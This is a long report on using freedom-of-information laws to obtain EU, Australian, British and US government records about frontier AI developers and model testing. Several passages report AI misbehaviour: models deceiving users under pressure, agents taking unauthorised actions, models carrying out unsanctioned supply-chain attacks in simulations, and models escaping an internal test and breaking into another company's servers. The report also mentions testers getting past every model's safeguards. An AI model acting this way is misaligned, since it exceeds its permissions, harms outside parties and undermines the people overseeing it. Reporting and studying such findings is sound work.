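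In 2024, journalists at Politico made a broader request (Gennet, 2024, in *Meetings*), which covered Vestager's and her cabinet's meetings with companies including the chipmaker Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral. The most clearly technical document they received was a report on how language models can strategically deceive their users under pressure. Officials had filed it with correspondence from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and had labelled it "public domain". The best evidence about AI capabilities in the file was therefore already public and did not come from a developer.

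### More recent meetings

OpenAI met the office of Teresa Ribera, Vestager's successor as competition commissioner, on 24 September 2025, according to AppleInsider. The minutes were public within about two weeks. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets* quotes them. OpenAI complained that it was difficult to compete with "entrenched companies", asked regulators to stop large platforms from locking in customers, and said that "access to key data is essential".

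The minutes do not name those companies, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech's Data Dominance* (2025) identified them as Google, Microsoft and Apple. In Reuters' *OpenAI flags competition concerns to EU regulators* (2025), OpenAI said its arguments had matched its public statements. This seems right, because in August OpenAI had published a blog post accusing Google of controlling access to data and creating bottlenecks in distribution. The minutes contain nothing about how OpenAI's models perform.

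The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which checks how EU institutions handle personal data, also publishes records of its meetings. In January 2026 its acting secretary general attended a dinner with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. The minutes (EDPS, 2026) deal with parental controls for ChatGPT. The agenda for a more technical workshop that May (EDPS, 2026) included a "technical deep dive" into OpenAI's Privacy Filter, but that session was about a privacy tool rather than the capabilities of the company's models.

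### How the Commission uses its access law

The three grounds for refusal in Regulation 1049/2001 that matter most for these files are commercial interests, investigations and unfinished decisions. None of them applies when there is an overriding public interest in disclosure, but this is seldom the case.

Officials sometimes claim that releasing documents would cause commercial harm when it is hard to see any. The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026) describes a request for letters from Meta, Google and Amazon to Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner. In May 2025 Roberto Viola, the top official in her department, refused to release them, saying disclosure could "undermine their commercial interests". The Commission released them after an appeal, a year after the original request. In the letters, Meta complained about slow regulation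 and Google mentioned its €4.5 billion investment in a Finnish data centre, which would have been of little use to rivals.

A Commission spokesman told the paper that the Commission released documents in nearly 80% of cases. That figure would include any case in which a requester wanted minutes and received only emails about arranging the meeting.

The exception for unfinished decisions applies only if disclosure would "seriously" undermine the decision-making process. TIME obtained OpenAI's white paper while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, so lobbying papers about a pending law can become public in time to influence the debate.

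Records of investigations are much harder to obtain. The EU's courts let the Commission presume that whole categories of documents, such as those in antitrust investigations, are confidential, so officials do not have to explain what harm releasing each document would cause. The requester can try to rebut the presumption or show an overriding public interest, but has to do so without seeing the documents, much as Flyers Rights did in its case against the FAA.

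In December 2024 the Commission wrote a list of these presumptions into its internal rules. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* criticises the list for including proceedings under the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's main laws on large online platforms. The campaign group says no court had approved a presumption for either law. If the group is right, the Commission has made it harder to study its enforcement against Google, Meta and Microsoft, which also develop AI. The rules also allow only EU citizens, and people or organisations based in the EU, to request documents.

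A requester who gets no answer by the first deadline can make a confirmatory application, as da Silva did. If the Commission misses the second deadline too, its silence legally counts as a refusal, so the requester can go to court or to the European Ombudsman.

The Ombudsman is free to use but cannot force the Commission to release anything. In 2024 the Ombudsman criticised the Commission for rejecting her recommendation to disclose documents about meetings with a maker of child-safety technology. In August 2025 Privacy International complained about a blanket refusal that covered even its own letters to the Commission. Privacy International was not eligible to complain because it is not based in the EU, but the Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the wider practice on her own initiative.

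In May 2025 the EU's General Court ruled against the Commission over text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of the drug company Pfizer. The Commission had told a New York Times reporter that it held no such documents. The court found that the reporter had produced good evidence that the messages existed, and that the Commission had given no "plausible explanation" for failing to find them. Someone who can show that officials took notes at a meeting with an AI developer could use the same argument if the Commission says it has no notes.

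### National governments

National governments can be more secretive than the Commission. Neus Vidal and Nasir Muftić spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of meetings and correspondence with big technology companies about AI. The German transparency organisation FragDenStaat published their investigation, and Vidal (2025) summarised it for The Good Lobby, a non-profit group. Most ministries replied, but many sent incomplete or heavily redacted records, and some documents were blacked out except for a few words.

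The governments gave quite different reasons for withholding information:

- In Britain, the Department for Business and Trade withheld the names of officials at the meetings as personal data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology refused the request because answering would exceed the legal cost limit.
- Germany's Federal Chancellery said the search would take extensive effort and might incur fees.
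- Ireland's enterprise department cited companies' commercial interests and their expectation of confidentiality.
- Spain's economic ministry classed minutes as internal notes, which its transparency law does not cover.
- Denmark's digital ministry said the meetings had taken place but nobody had taken minutes.

Seven governments are too few to support a ranking, and the researchers studied lobbying rather than technical evidence. Their results still matter to anyone looking for capability claims, because no one can find those claims in readouts that officials never wrote or will not release. Refusals based on cost are probably the easiest to avoid, because a requester can ask about one meeting instead of all of them.

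Members of parliament can sometimes get basic information about meetings without an FOI request. In 2026 the German government answered a parliamentary question about its meetings with companies including OpenAI. The Bundestag published the answer, which gives dates, subjects and the job titles of the companies' representatives, much like a meeting diary.

### Access to frontier models

The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose AI models, including frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of capability. Large technology companies successfully lobbied for a weaker code of practice for these models, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, which drew on interviews with insiders and on lobbying papers.

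In 2026 OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. At the time, Europeans were worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos, which the EU could not yet examine. If officials test a model themselves, their results will be far better evidence of its capabilities than anything in the earlier meeting files.

The public may have trouble getting such results. The AI Act has its own confidentiality rules for the reports that developers must file, and the Commission could use the Regulation's security exception, which has no public-interest test, to withhold a result showing that a model can break into computer networks.

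## Australian and British records of meetings with frontier developers

Australia and Britain each have a government institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and ministers in both countries regularly meet companies that build it. People requesting records have obtained papers on meetings with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Like the European Commission's files, these papers are mostly about policy and investment. Better evidence about capabilities comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself but keeps much of its research private.

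### The Australian brief on Anthropic

On 1 April 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to meet the Australian prime minister and two ministers responsible for technology. Officials wrote a five-page brief (MB26-000140) for the ministers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026) contains a redacted copy.

In a passage of the brief on what AI can do, headed "Mr Amodei's public views on AI capabilities and impacts", officials summarised Amodei's warnings that far more capable systems could emerge within the next few years and that AI could displace up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Judging by the heading, none of this came from Anthropic in confidence.

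Officials also listed things people had used Claude for, including building child-welfare software and speeding up research on fusion energy and nuclear deterrence. They gave no source for the list and no measure of how well Claude had performed, and they wrote "Nil" under "Data referenced".

Amodei may have said more in the meeting itself, but there may be no record of it. The minister's office requested the brief on a form, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released in a separate file. The form has "No" beside both "Departmental Rep" and "Record of Meeting". The prime minister's staff could still have taken notes.

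In February an Anthropic employee proposed an event in Canberra where the company would "demonstrate frontier capabilities such as agents" (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) to Australian politicians. The employee also suggested a private question-and-answer session between Amodei and members of parliament. Australia's FOI Act covers government agencies and ministers' official documents, so it would not cover notes taken by a member who is not a minister.

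### The technical safety meeting

The most promising record in the industry department's file is the agenda for a one-hour "Technical AI Safety Discussion" between Anthropic and Australian officials. It sets aside 15 minutes for model safety, including how Anthropic evaluates its models and carries out red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The next 15 minutes are for reporting to governments, including what Anthropic would do about a public safety crisis.

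The department withheld the fourth item, also 15 minutes long, under section 33(a)(i) of the FOI Act, which protects national security. That item could equally have been about a dangerous ability of Anthropic's models or about protecting government computers. The released items are about methods and include no results. Still, a requester could use the agenda to ask for specific documents, such as slides or notes on Anthropic's evaluations.

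Officials' notes exist for at least one other meeting with Anthropic, on 12 March. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Anthropic AI MOU* (2026) includes the covering email but not the notes, which the department withheld as information given in confidence (section 45) and internal deliberation (section 47C). An adviser had suggested using part of that meeting to discuss "model training", which may well have meant copyright rather than technical matters, since the two sides disagreed about whether developers could train models on copyrighted work.

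The same file contains the text of a non-legally binding memorandum of understanding between Anthropic and the government, which provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute on "emerging AI capabilities". Future records of those exchanges could be much more informative than the ministerial briefs, but they may also be harder to obtain. On 13 March a senior official circulated a draft "Confidentiality Deed" with the memorandum, and a signed deed would make it easier to refuse requests under section 45.

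Australian ministers had raised safety with Anthropic before. For a meeting with Amodei in India that February, officials listed a commitment to work with Australia on "frontier AI safety and security" among the government's aims, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Bilateral* (2026). The department withheld the rest of the sentence describing that commitment under section 33(a) and everything under "What they want".

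### Two departments' redactions of the same brief

The prime minister's department also released brief MB26-000140, in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026). The visible text is nearly identical, but the two departments made different redactions and relied on different exemptions:

| Passage | Industry department | Prime minister's department |
|---|---|---|
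| Second point under "What they want" | Withheld: s 47C | Withheld: s 47C |
| The government's dealings with other AI companies | "is also in", then a gap | The gap covers those words too |
| Australia's place in Anthropic's data-centre plans | Apparently withheld: s 45, possibly with s 47C | Released |
| Passage just before the copyright consultation | Withheld: s 45 | Withheld: s 47G(1)(a) |
| Passage just after the copyright consultation | Withheld: s 33(a)(i) and s 47G(1)(a) | Withheld: s 33(a)(i) and s 33(a)(iii) |
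| "Sensitivities" | Withheld: s 33(a)(iii) | Withheld: s 33(a)(iii) |

Section 33(a)(iii) protects international relations, and section 47G(1)(a) protects a company from unreasonable harm to its business.

Only the prime minister's department released the sentence saying that Anthropic had indicated Australia was "high on its list" of places to build data centres. The company wanted to build outside the United States, in democracies that shared its values. The industry department's copy has an empty bullet point in the same place. The industry department released the brief three times, in response to different requests, and the sentence is missing each time.

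The choice of exemption may explain the difference. The prime minister's department used section 47G where its counterpart relied on section 45. Only section 47G has a public-interest test, so the department had to consider whether the public should see each passage.

Anthropic had already made much of this public. In a media release on 10 March, it said it was "exploring opportunities to expand our compute capacity in Australia" and linked this to its belief that democracies should lead in AI. The phrase "high on its list" went only a little further, so the industry department's decision to withhold that sentence looks excessive. But the prime minister's department also withheld most of the other redacted passages, so it would be wrong to assume that they are all equally harmless.

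The comparison also shows that a requester can learn more by asking several bodies for the same record. The industry department released the words "is also in", which the prime minister's department withheld. Those words suggest that the government was already in some kind of talks with other AI companies.

### What Treasury released

Jim Chalmers, the Australian treasurer, also had a brief for a meeting with Amodei on 1 April. In it, Treasury officials wrote that Anthropic's proposed US$15 billion investment in model development and data centres was "contingent on clarity of copyright settings". The Lawyer Mag's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* quotes the brief from a report in the Australian Financial Review.

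Anthropic wanted to know how much it might owe rights holders, including a "long tail" of small ones who are difficult to identify and pay individually. It was not asking for an exemption from copyright law, which the government had ruled out. The company's media release did not mention copyright, but newspapers had already reported that copyright was an obstacle to its plans.

Officials also disputed Anthropic's account of American law. According to the file Treasury (2026) released, the company had claimed that the legal status of copyright in the United States was settled, relying on "fair use", a doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Officials told Chalmers that the question was "at present, not settled". They counted 81 American lawsuits on AI and copyright as of February 2026, and noted that the White House wanted the courts to decide.

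The officials were right, although Anthropic's position had some support. An American judge had found that training AI on lawfully acquired books did not breach copyright, but that using pirated copies did. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case. Amodei had also argued for fair use in public, so Anthropic was apparently telling officials much the same thing it said publicly. The disagreement was about law and is not evidence of what Claude can do.

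The Treasury file may also explain some of the gaps in MB26-000140. Both departments withheld a passage just before the section on copyright consultation, and the withheld passage may be about the same investment condition. They also withheld the "Sensitivities" section to protect international relations. That section might be about Anthropic's dispute with the US government over military uses of Claude, which Treasury described openly, but this is a guess.

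Treasury's only figures on Claude measure how much people use it. Officials wrote that Australia ranked seventh of 116 countries for usage, but Anthropic's media release, attached to the same brief, ranked it fourth relative to population. Both rankings come from Anthropic's Economic Index, perhaps from different editions.

### OpenAI's Australian meetings

Four Australian departments have released papers on OpenAI's meetings in 2025. The papers mostly cover data centres, worker training and how the government buys software. Treasury's *Meeting Brief* (2025) cites media reports for the company's plan to open a Sydney office, although OpenAI had emailed the industry minister's office about it weeks earlier. The Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief* (2025) mentions that OpenAI planned to share technical information with Britain's AI Security Institute, but includes none of that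 information.

The largest file, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), includes a brief for a meeting on 30 June 2025. Officials noted that the US Department of Defense had awarded OpenAI a $200 million contract to develop "prototype frontier AI capabilities", and that there was "limited public reporting on the nature of the models". This suggests that officials were relying on the press for information about OpenAI's military work and that the company had not briefed them on it privately.

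OpenAI described its products in a one-page note that it sent the minister's office in October 2025. The company said ChatGPT would estimate whether a user was under 18 and, if so, apply stricter rules. It also said it had done "extensive testing" of its video generator, Sora 2, before launch. It did not say how often the age estimates were wrong or what the tests had found. OpenAI said the note was about features it had already announced.

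A document marked confidential did not necessarily contain anything unusual. On 4 December an OpenAI employee sent officials a summary of the company's Australian plans "in strict confidence", and OpenAI announced the plans the next day.

The department withheld more than 20 consecutive pages of the file under section 45 and section 47(1)(b), which protects information that would lose commercial value if released. The pages follow emails arranging a meeting in November 2025, a few weeks before OpenAI announced a data-centre partnership in Sydney, so they are probably about that deal, though they could include technical material.

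The meeting most likely to have covered sensitive capabilities was with the Office of National Intelligence (ONI), which section 7 of the FOI Act exempts entirely. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had a half-hour appointment at the prime minister's department. According to an email released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025), OpenAI would also meet "ONI" for two hours that day. The email doesn't give the purpose of the longer meeting.

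### Peter Kyle's meetings in Britain

In early 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, held a series of meetings with the heads of AI companies. The official list from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) is not very informative. It gives the same one-line purpose for the 6 January meetings with Anthropic, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD.

Documents released under FOI add some detail. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) summarises the redacted papers:

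- Kyle met Amodei on 10 February, and Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, on 6 January and 21 March. They discussed the energy that AI needs and the future of international AI summits. Kyle also explained why the government had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- At a meeting with OpenAI on 10 February, which Sam Altman attended, they discussed digital government, including a planned digital wallet.
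- The same day Kyle met DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. They discussed digital inclusion, and Kyle asked for a further talk about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at any task.

The request for a talk on AGI is the closest these readouts come to discussing capabilities. It shows that Kyle wanted to hear more, but not what Hassabis believed or how far DeepMind had got. If the second talk took place, its readout would be more useful than the first, because AGI would have been the main subject.

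DSIT would probably resist releasing the technical parts. In response to the request for papers on Kyle's meetings with Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, it argued that disclosure would have a "chilling effect", making ministers and companies less willing to explore new policy ideas. It also said that companies would become reluctant to deal with the department, and that revealing how they had developed their technologies could harm them commercially.

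The Information Commissioner has accepted a refusal on similar grounds. In December 2025 the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) upheld the department's decision to withhold papers on ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. The department had cited commercial interests and the effective conduct of public affairs. Because the ruling concerned an investment, it is only a rough guide to how the Commissioner would treat a request for safety test results.

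Some British releases show a gap between what was announced and what happened. In July 2025 the government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered, among other things, the use of AI in public services. IT Brief UK describes the response to a later FOI request. According to the company Valliance, the response indicated that no trials had taken place. The lack of trials is a shortfall in what the partnership had delivered and isn't evidence about how good OpenAI's models were.

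### What the AI Security Institute keeps secret

The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, so FOI requests about its work should probably go there. Requests about its administration can succeed. DSIT took a week to partly answer questions about who could attend one of the institute's conferences and what it would cost (*Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference*, 2024).

The government is much less open about which models the institute tests. In January 2026 a member of parliament noted that DeepMind had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces the exchange. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing or can access. He cited commercial and security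 sensitivities, and said the institute aimed to publish results where it could.

The government has not applied this policy consistently. That September it was criticised because Anthropic had reportedly kept a new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute until after its launch. In response, a Cabinet Office spokesperson volunteered that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI may have agreed to the disclosure, but the statement suggests that naming a tested model is not always harmful, and that the government is more willing to do so when it makes the institute look good.

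Parliament has also had some trouble getting access. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director in September that a committee of MPs had waited almost two months for an answer to its meeting request. The institute's eventual reply proposed a date when members would be away.

### What the institute publishes

The institute has become considerably more open about its results. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the first results, published in May 2024, identified the five models only by colour: red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Readers could learn what some leading models were able to do, but they could not check any particular company's claims.

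In December 2025 the institute published a report on trends across more than 30 models. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the institute found that models had far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, and that it could get around the safeguards of every model it tested.

By 2026 it was publishing detailed results for named models. In April it reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. Even one success is enough to show that the model could complete the attack, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere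 from about 7% to 65%.

In September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack involves tampering with software that other people will later use. The finding is unflattering to OpenAI and far more specific than anything in the ministerial papers.

### Would more disclosure end voluntary testing?

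The main argument for secrecy is that developers do not have to cooperate. A minister confirmed in October 2025 that they submit models voluntarily (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The institute has no regulatory power and does not learn how the leading models are trained (The Star, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026). Developers could stop submitting models if FOI releases embarrassed them or exposed their secrets, and the government would then know less about dangerous capabilities.

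Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute shows that a developer can refuse access to a model, but it doesn't show that publicity leads developers to refuse. Anthropic had not explained the decision, and it reportedly gave comparable American organisations access. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. Anthropic may have disliked the institute's publicity, since testers had caught Anthropic's agents taking unauthorised actions in August. However, OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra even though testers had caught its agents too.

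Developers kept submitting models after the institute began publishing critical results, which is good evidence that they can tolerate some disclosure, but not that they would tolerate FOI releases. When the institute publishes a result, it chooses the timing and leaves out details that could help an attacker. With an FOI request, an outsider chooses the subject, and a developer that objects to the release cannot itself appeal under the British Act, so a cautious company might reasonably worry about FOI.

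The argument for confidentiality is fairly strong for full test reports, which could reveal how a model works or how to misuse it, but much weaker for a dated list of the models tested. Such a list would tell competitors little and would help the public interpret what the institute publishes. If there is no published result for a model, outsiders usually can't tell whether the institute never tested it or tested it and kept the result private, so they can't judge whether the published results are typical.

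Making testing compulsory would remove most of the concern about cooperation. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, called for compulsory testing after the news about Mythos 5.1, saying that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth" (quoted by TNW). Officials could still withhold results on commercial or security grounds, but they could no longer argue that releasing results would lose them access to the next model.

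British test results may also end up in Australian files. In May 2026 the two countries' institutes agreed to share information on frontier capabilities, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. Requesters could then ask either government for the results, but both countries' FOI laws have an exemption for information that another government supplied in confidence.

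## The lawsuit over the White House framework for reviewing AI models

American officials also examine frontier models before release, but the White House has refused to publish the framework they follow. In September 2026 Protect Democracy, a non-profit group that campaigns against authoritarian government, sued four agencies under FOIA to obtain it. The agencies have not released the framework, but they had to list the records they were withholding, and that list gives a little information about how the reviews work.

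### The framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to set up classified benchmarks for deciding when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government up to 30 days of exclusive access to a covered model. Selected "trusted partners" would also get the model before its general release. According to Mondaq, the order expressly authorises no licensing or permit requirement, and an earlier plan would have given officials 90 days.

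The White House said it had met the deadline but would not publish the framework. Officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people briefed on White House meetings who talked to the news site Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) summarises their account. The framework reportedly covers only closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, and defines neither condition clearly. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees would face restrictions on using it.

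Developers had reason to doubt how voluntary the framework was. On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive. As a result, the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 went offline worldwide. Mythos 5 came back first for trusted partners only, and BIS lifted the last controls on 30 June.

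### The request and the suit

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent the same request to BIS, the Treasury, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The request, *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), asks for the framework's full text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asks for the terms, companies and legal authority behind GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities with AI companies.

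Protect Democracy did not ask for test results, and its *Complaint* (2026) expressly excludes the classified benchmarks and thresholds. Even if the group wins completely, the records would therefore show how the government reviews models, and perhaps which abilities worry officials, but not how any model performed.

Protect Democracy asked for expedited processing, which FOIA offers when a requester's main work is informing the public and the subject is urgent. ONCD said it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". BIS and the Treasury missed the ten-day deadline for deciding on the request to expedite, and OSTP told the group to resend its letter by another route. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, three days before the ordinary deadline for ONCD, BIS and the Treasury. It asked the court to order all four agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to produce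 the records, with a Vaughn index, by the end of the month.

The group gave three reasons for the hurry. First, the legal protections that GOLD EAGLE relies on were due to expire on 30 September, and Congress was debating whether to extend them. Second, developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so any rules made public a year later might describe a process that no longer existed. Third, in July, OpenAI models had escaped an internal test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed accounts within about six weeks, but nobody outside the review process could tell whether the government tested for that kind of behaviour.

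In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers also urged the president to release the framework. Semafor counted more than two dozen organisations that signed the letter, from both the left and the right.

### The 132 pages and the narrower request

OSTP produced its first records surprisingly quickly, sending 132 pages by 15 September. Protect Democracy shared them with the AI critic Gary Marcus. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found almost everything of interest blanked out. The first page did identify Michael Kratsios, OSTP's director, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, as participants in the discussion.

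The same day, the two sides told the court that Protect Democracy had narrowed its request to four categories. This probably made the search easier, but it also meant the agencies no longer had to produce a list of participating developers. Protect Democracy had originally asked which companies were taking part in the framework or had been considered for it. It now asked for documents identifying the trusted partners, who get early access to a model but need not have developed one.

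The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government later declined to produce key documents "despite an agreement" reached in September. That phrase may make the refusal sound more like a broken promise than it was. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead counsel, had told Marcus that she expected an agreement on a production schedule. Such a schedule normally sets what an agency will search for and when it will reply, but leaves the agency free to claim exemptions.

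### The index of 30 October

On 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, ONCD replied on behalf of all four agencies. It withheld 30 records, 60 pages in total, and said it could not reasonably separate any part for release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its Vaughn index:

| What Protect Democracy asked for | What the index lists | Exemptions claimed |
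|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a seven-page Word document dated 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Documents identifying trusted partners | 27 emails and one Commerce Department letter to AI laboratories, 46 pages, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| Legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE | Seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 5 |
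| GOLD EAGLE's terms, as given to AI companies | Nothing | None |

The first entry confirms that a written framework exists and that officials had a version of it one day before their deadline. Seven pages is short for a document that must cover exclusive access, secure handling, reviews by several agencies and the choice of partners. This fits the report that the framework leaves important terms undefined. Officials may settle many details separately with each developer, or keep them in the classified benchmarks.

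Officials began sending messages about trusted partners on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so the government was deciding who could use unreleased models before it had finished the rules. The timing suggests the earliest messages dealt with Mythos 5, which was then returning to a limited group, or with new OpenAI models. On 26 June CNBC reported that OpenAI was restricting those models to trusted partners at the government's request.

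The government said it withheld the names because they came from confidential customer lists that ONCD had received for national security purposes. Presumably the developers proposed customers and officials cleared them. Protect Democracy had worried that the government might grant access as a political favour. If the candidates came from the companies' lists, officials had less freedom to choose their friends, but they could still have rejected their opponents. Settling whether access was political would require the names of both the approved and the rejected customers.

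The 28 messages from the 12 weeks average less than two pages each, which is about right for a list of names but too short for a detailed evaluation. The number of messages is not a count of partners, developers or models. One email could clear fifty customers, for example.

The government pointed to only one record on legal authority, a draft written nine days before the president signed the final order. The draft's description mentions a discussion of authorities between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on the law. If the search was thorough, the four agencies had no separate document naming a statute that authorised either programme. This supports Protect Democracy's complaint that the government has never identified one. But the Justice Department was not a defendant and may hold fuller legal advice.

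The draft might also show how the 90-day review became a 30-day one, which nothing in the index does. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly withdrew an earlier version of the order weeks before 2 June, after technology executives had gathered for the signing.

The missing GOLD EAGLE terms are harder to explain. When the White House announced GOLD EAGLE in July, it said the clearinghouse had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may have missed the documents. Protect Democracy could challenge the adequacy of the search for these terms without having to defeat any exemption.

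### What the index reveals about capabilities

The index describes the trusted partners as cleared for access to a "covered model". Under the executive order, a covered model is one whose capabilities pass the classified threshold, so officials had apparently judged that at least one unreleased model passed that threshold. The index does not name any model, list the tests or give scores.

The benchmarks were not due until 1 August, and the earliest messages date from June, so the phrase may be a label that someone applied when compiling the index rather than a formal judgement by officials. If officials did make such a judgement, the index doesn't show which model it concerned or whether that model's abilities went beyond what its developer later told the public. The index therefore gives no evidence of a capability gap in either direction.

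### The four exemptions

Protect Democracy set out its arguments on 1 September, before the government had named the exemptions it was claiming, so those arguments address some of the government's grounds better than others.

**Exemption 1**, for national security, covers properly classified records. The government claimed it for the framework and all 28 messages, but not for the draft order. In the letter, the government said that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security".

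Protect Democracy has a good reply on the framework. The executive order calls for classified benchmarks but never says that the framework should be classified. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that officials would not "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The next day, the government also went through the framework with several companies.

The official may have been speaking loosely, or the government may have classified the document later. Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which sets the standing rules on classification, lets officials classify a record after someone has requested it, but only document by document and under a senior official's direction. A judge could ask when the document was classified and who approved it. If the government can show that the classification was proper, the anonymous remark will not help much, because judges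 usually defer to agencies' predictions about national security.

The classification claim is more plausible for the partners' names. A foreign intelligence service with a full list would know whose computers to attack to reach an unreleased model. But the developers received these names by email or letter, and each partner must know that it has access. The government would need to explain how names shared so widely were still classified.

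FOIA's Exemption 3 applies where another statute requires secrecy. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to report cyber threats to the government and exempts from FOIA the "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that they share. An indicator might be the technical description of a flaw in a program, and a defensive measure might be a method of blocking an attack that uses the flaw.

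The secrecy rule protects what companies share with the government, so it looks like a poor fit for the framework, which the government wrote itself and then showed to companies. The Act's definition of a defensive measure includes procedures, and the government might argue that this covers a procedure for reviewing dangerous models. But the definition concerns measures applied to an information system to deal with a threat or vulnerability. A list of customers is not obviously an indicator or a measure either.

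Protect Democracy had already written that the Act's protections "shield participants' information sharing" and do not authorise the clearinghouse itself. It was arguing about legal authority, but the same reading would limit the exemption. The Act's expiry date probably makes no difference, because the Act continues to protect information that companies shared before any lapse, and all 30 records date from before 30 September.

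The government claimed Exemption 4, which covers confidential commercial information, only for the messages about trusted partners. It is probably the strongest ground for withholding the names. Under the *Argus Leader* test, the exemption depends mainly on whether the developers customarily keep their customer lists private, and most companies do. The messages came from officials, but the D.C. Circuit held in the Boeing case that an agency can withhold its own words if they would reveal what a company told it.

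The exemption is weaker for everything else in the messages. Approving a group of customers for a particular model is a government decision, and officials could release a sentence about it with the names removed. A partner's name is no longer secret once the partner has announced its own access. ONCD's claim that it could not separate a single passage from 46 pages of correspondence is therefore hard to believe, although the judges in the Boeing case accepted a similar claim when the requester could not produce evidence against it.

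**Exemption 5** protects internal government papers that a court would treat as privileged. The government cited the privileges for communications with the president and close advisers, for deliberation before a decision, and for lawyers' advice. The draft order fits all three well because it came before the decision and contained discussions with government lawyers, so Protect Democracy will probably not get it.

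Officials said in August that they had finished the framework. The deliberative privilege protects the discussion that leads to a policy, but an agency generally cannot use it to keep an adopted policy secret. The exemption's wording is also limited to communications within or between agencies. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to papers exchanged with outside groups that were pursuing their own interests. AI companies were surely pursuing theirs when they discussed how the government would review their products.

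The government could respond that the version of 31 July may not have been final, since Forlini reported that the companies had come to review the "current draft". The privilege for presidential communications can also cover final documents. But a federal judge in the same district court ruled in 2013 that the privilege did not cover an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid that the White House had circulated widely within the government. Protect Democracy could argue that showing the framework to private companies went further than circulating a document within the government.

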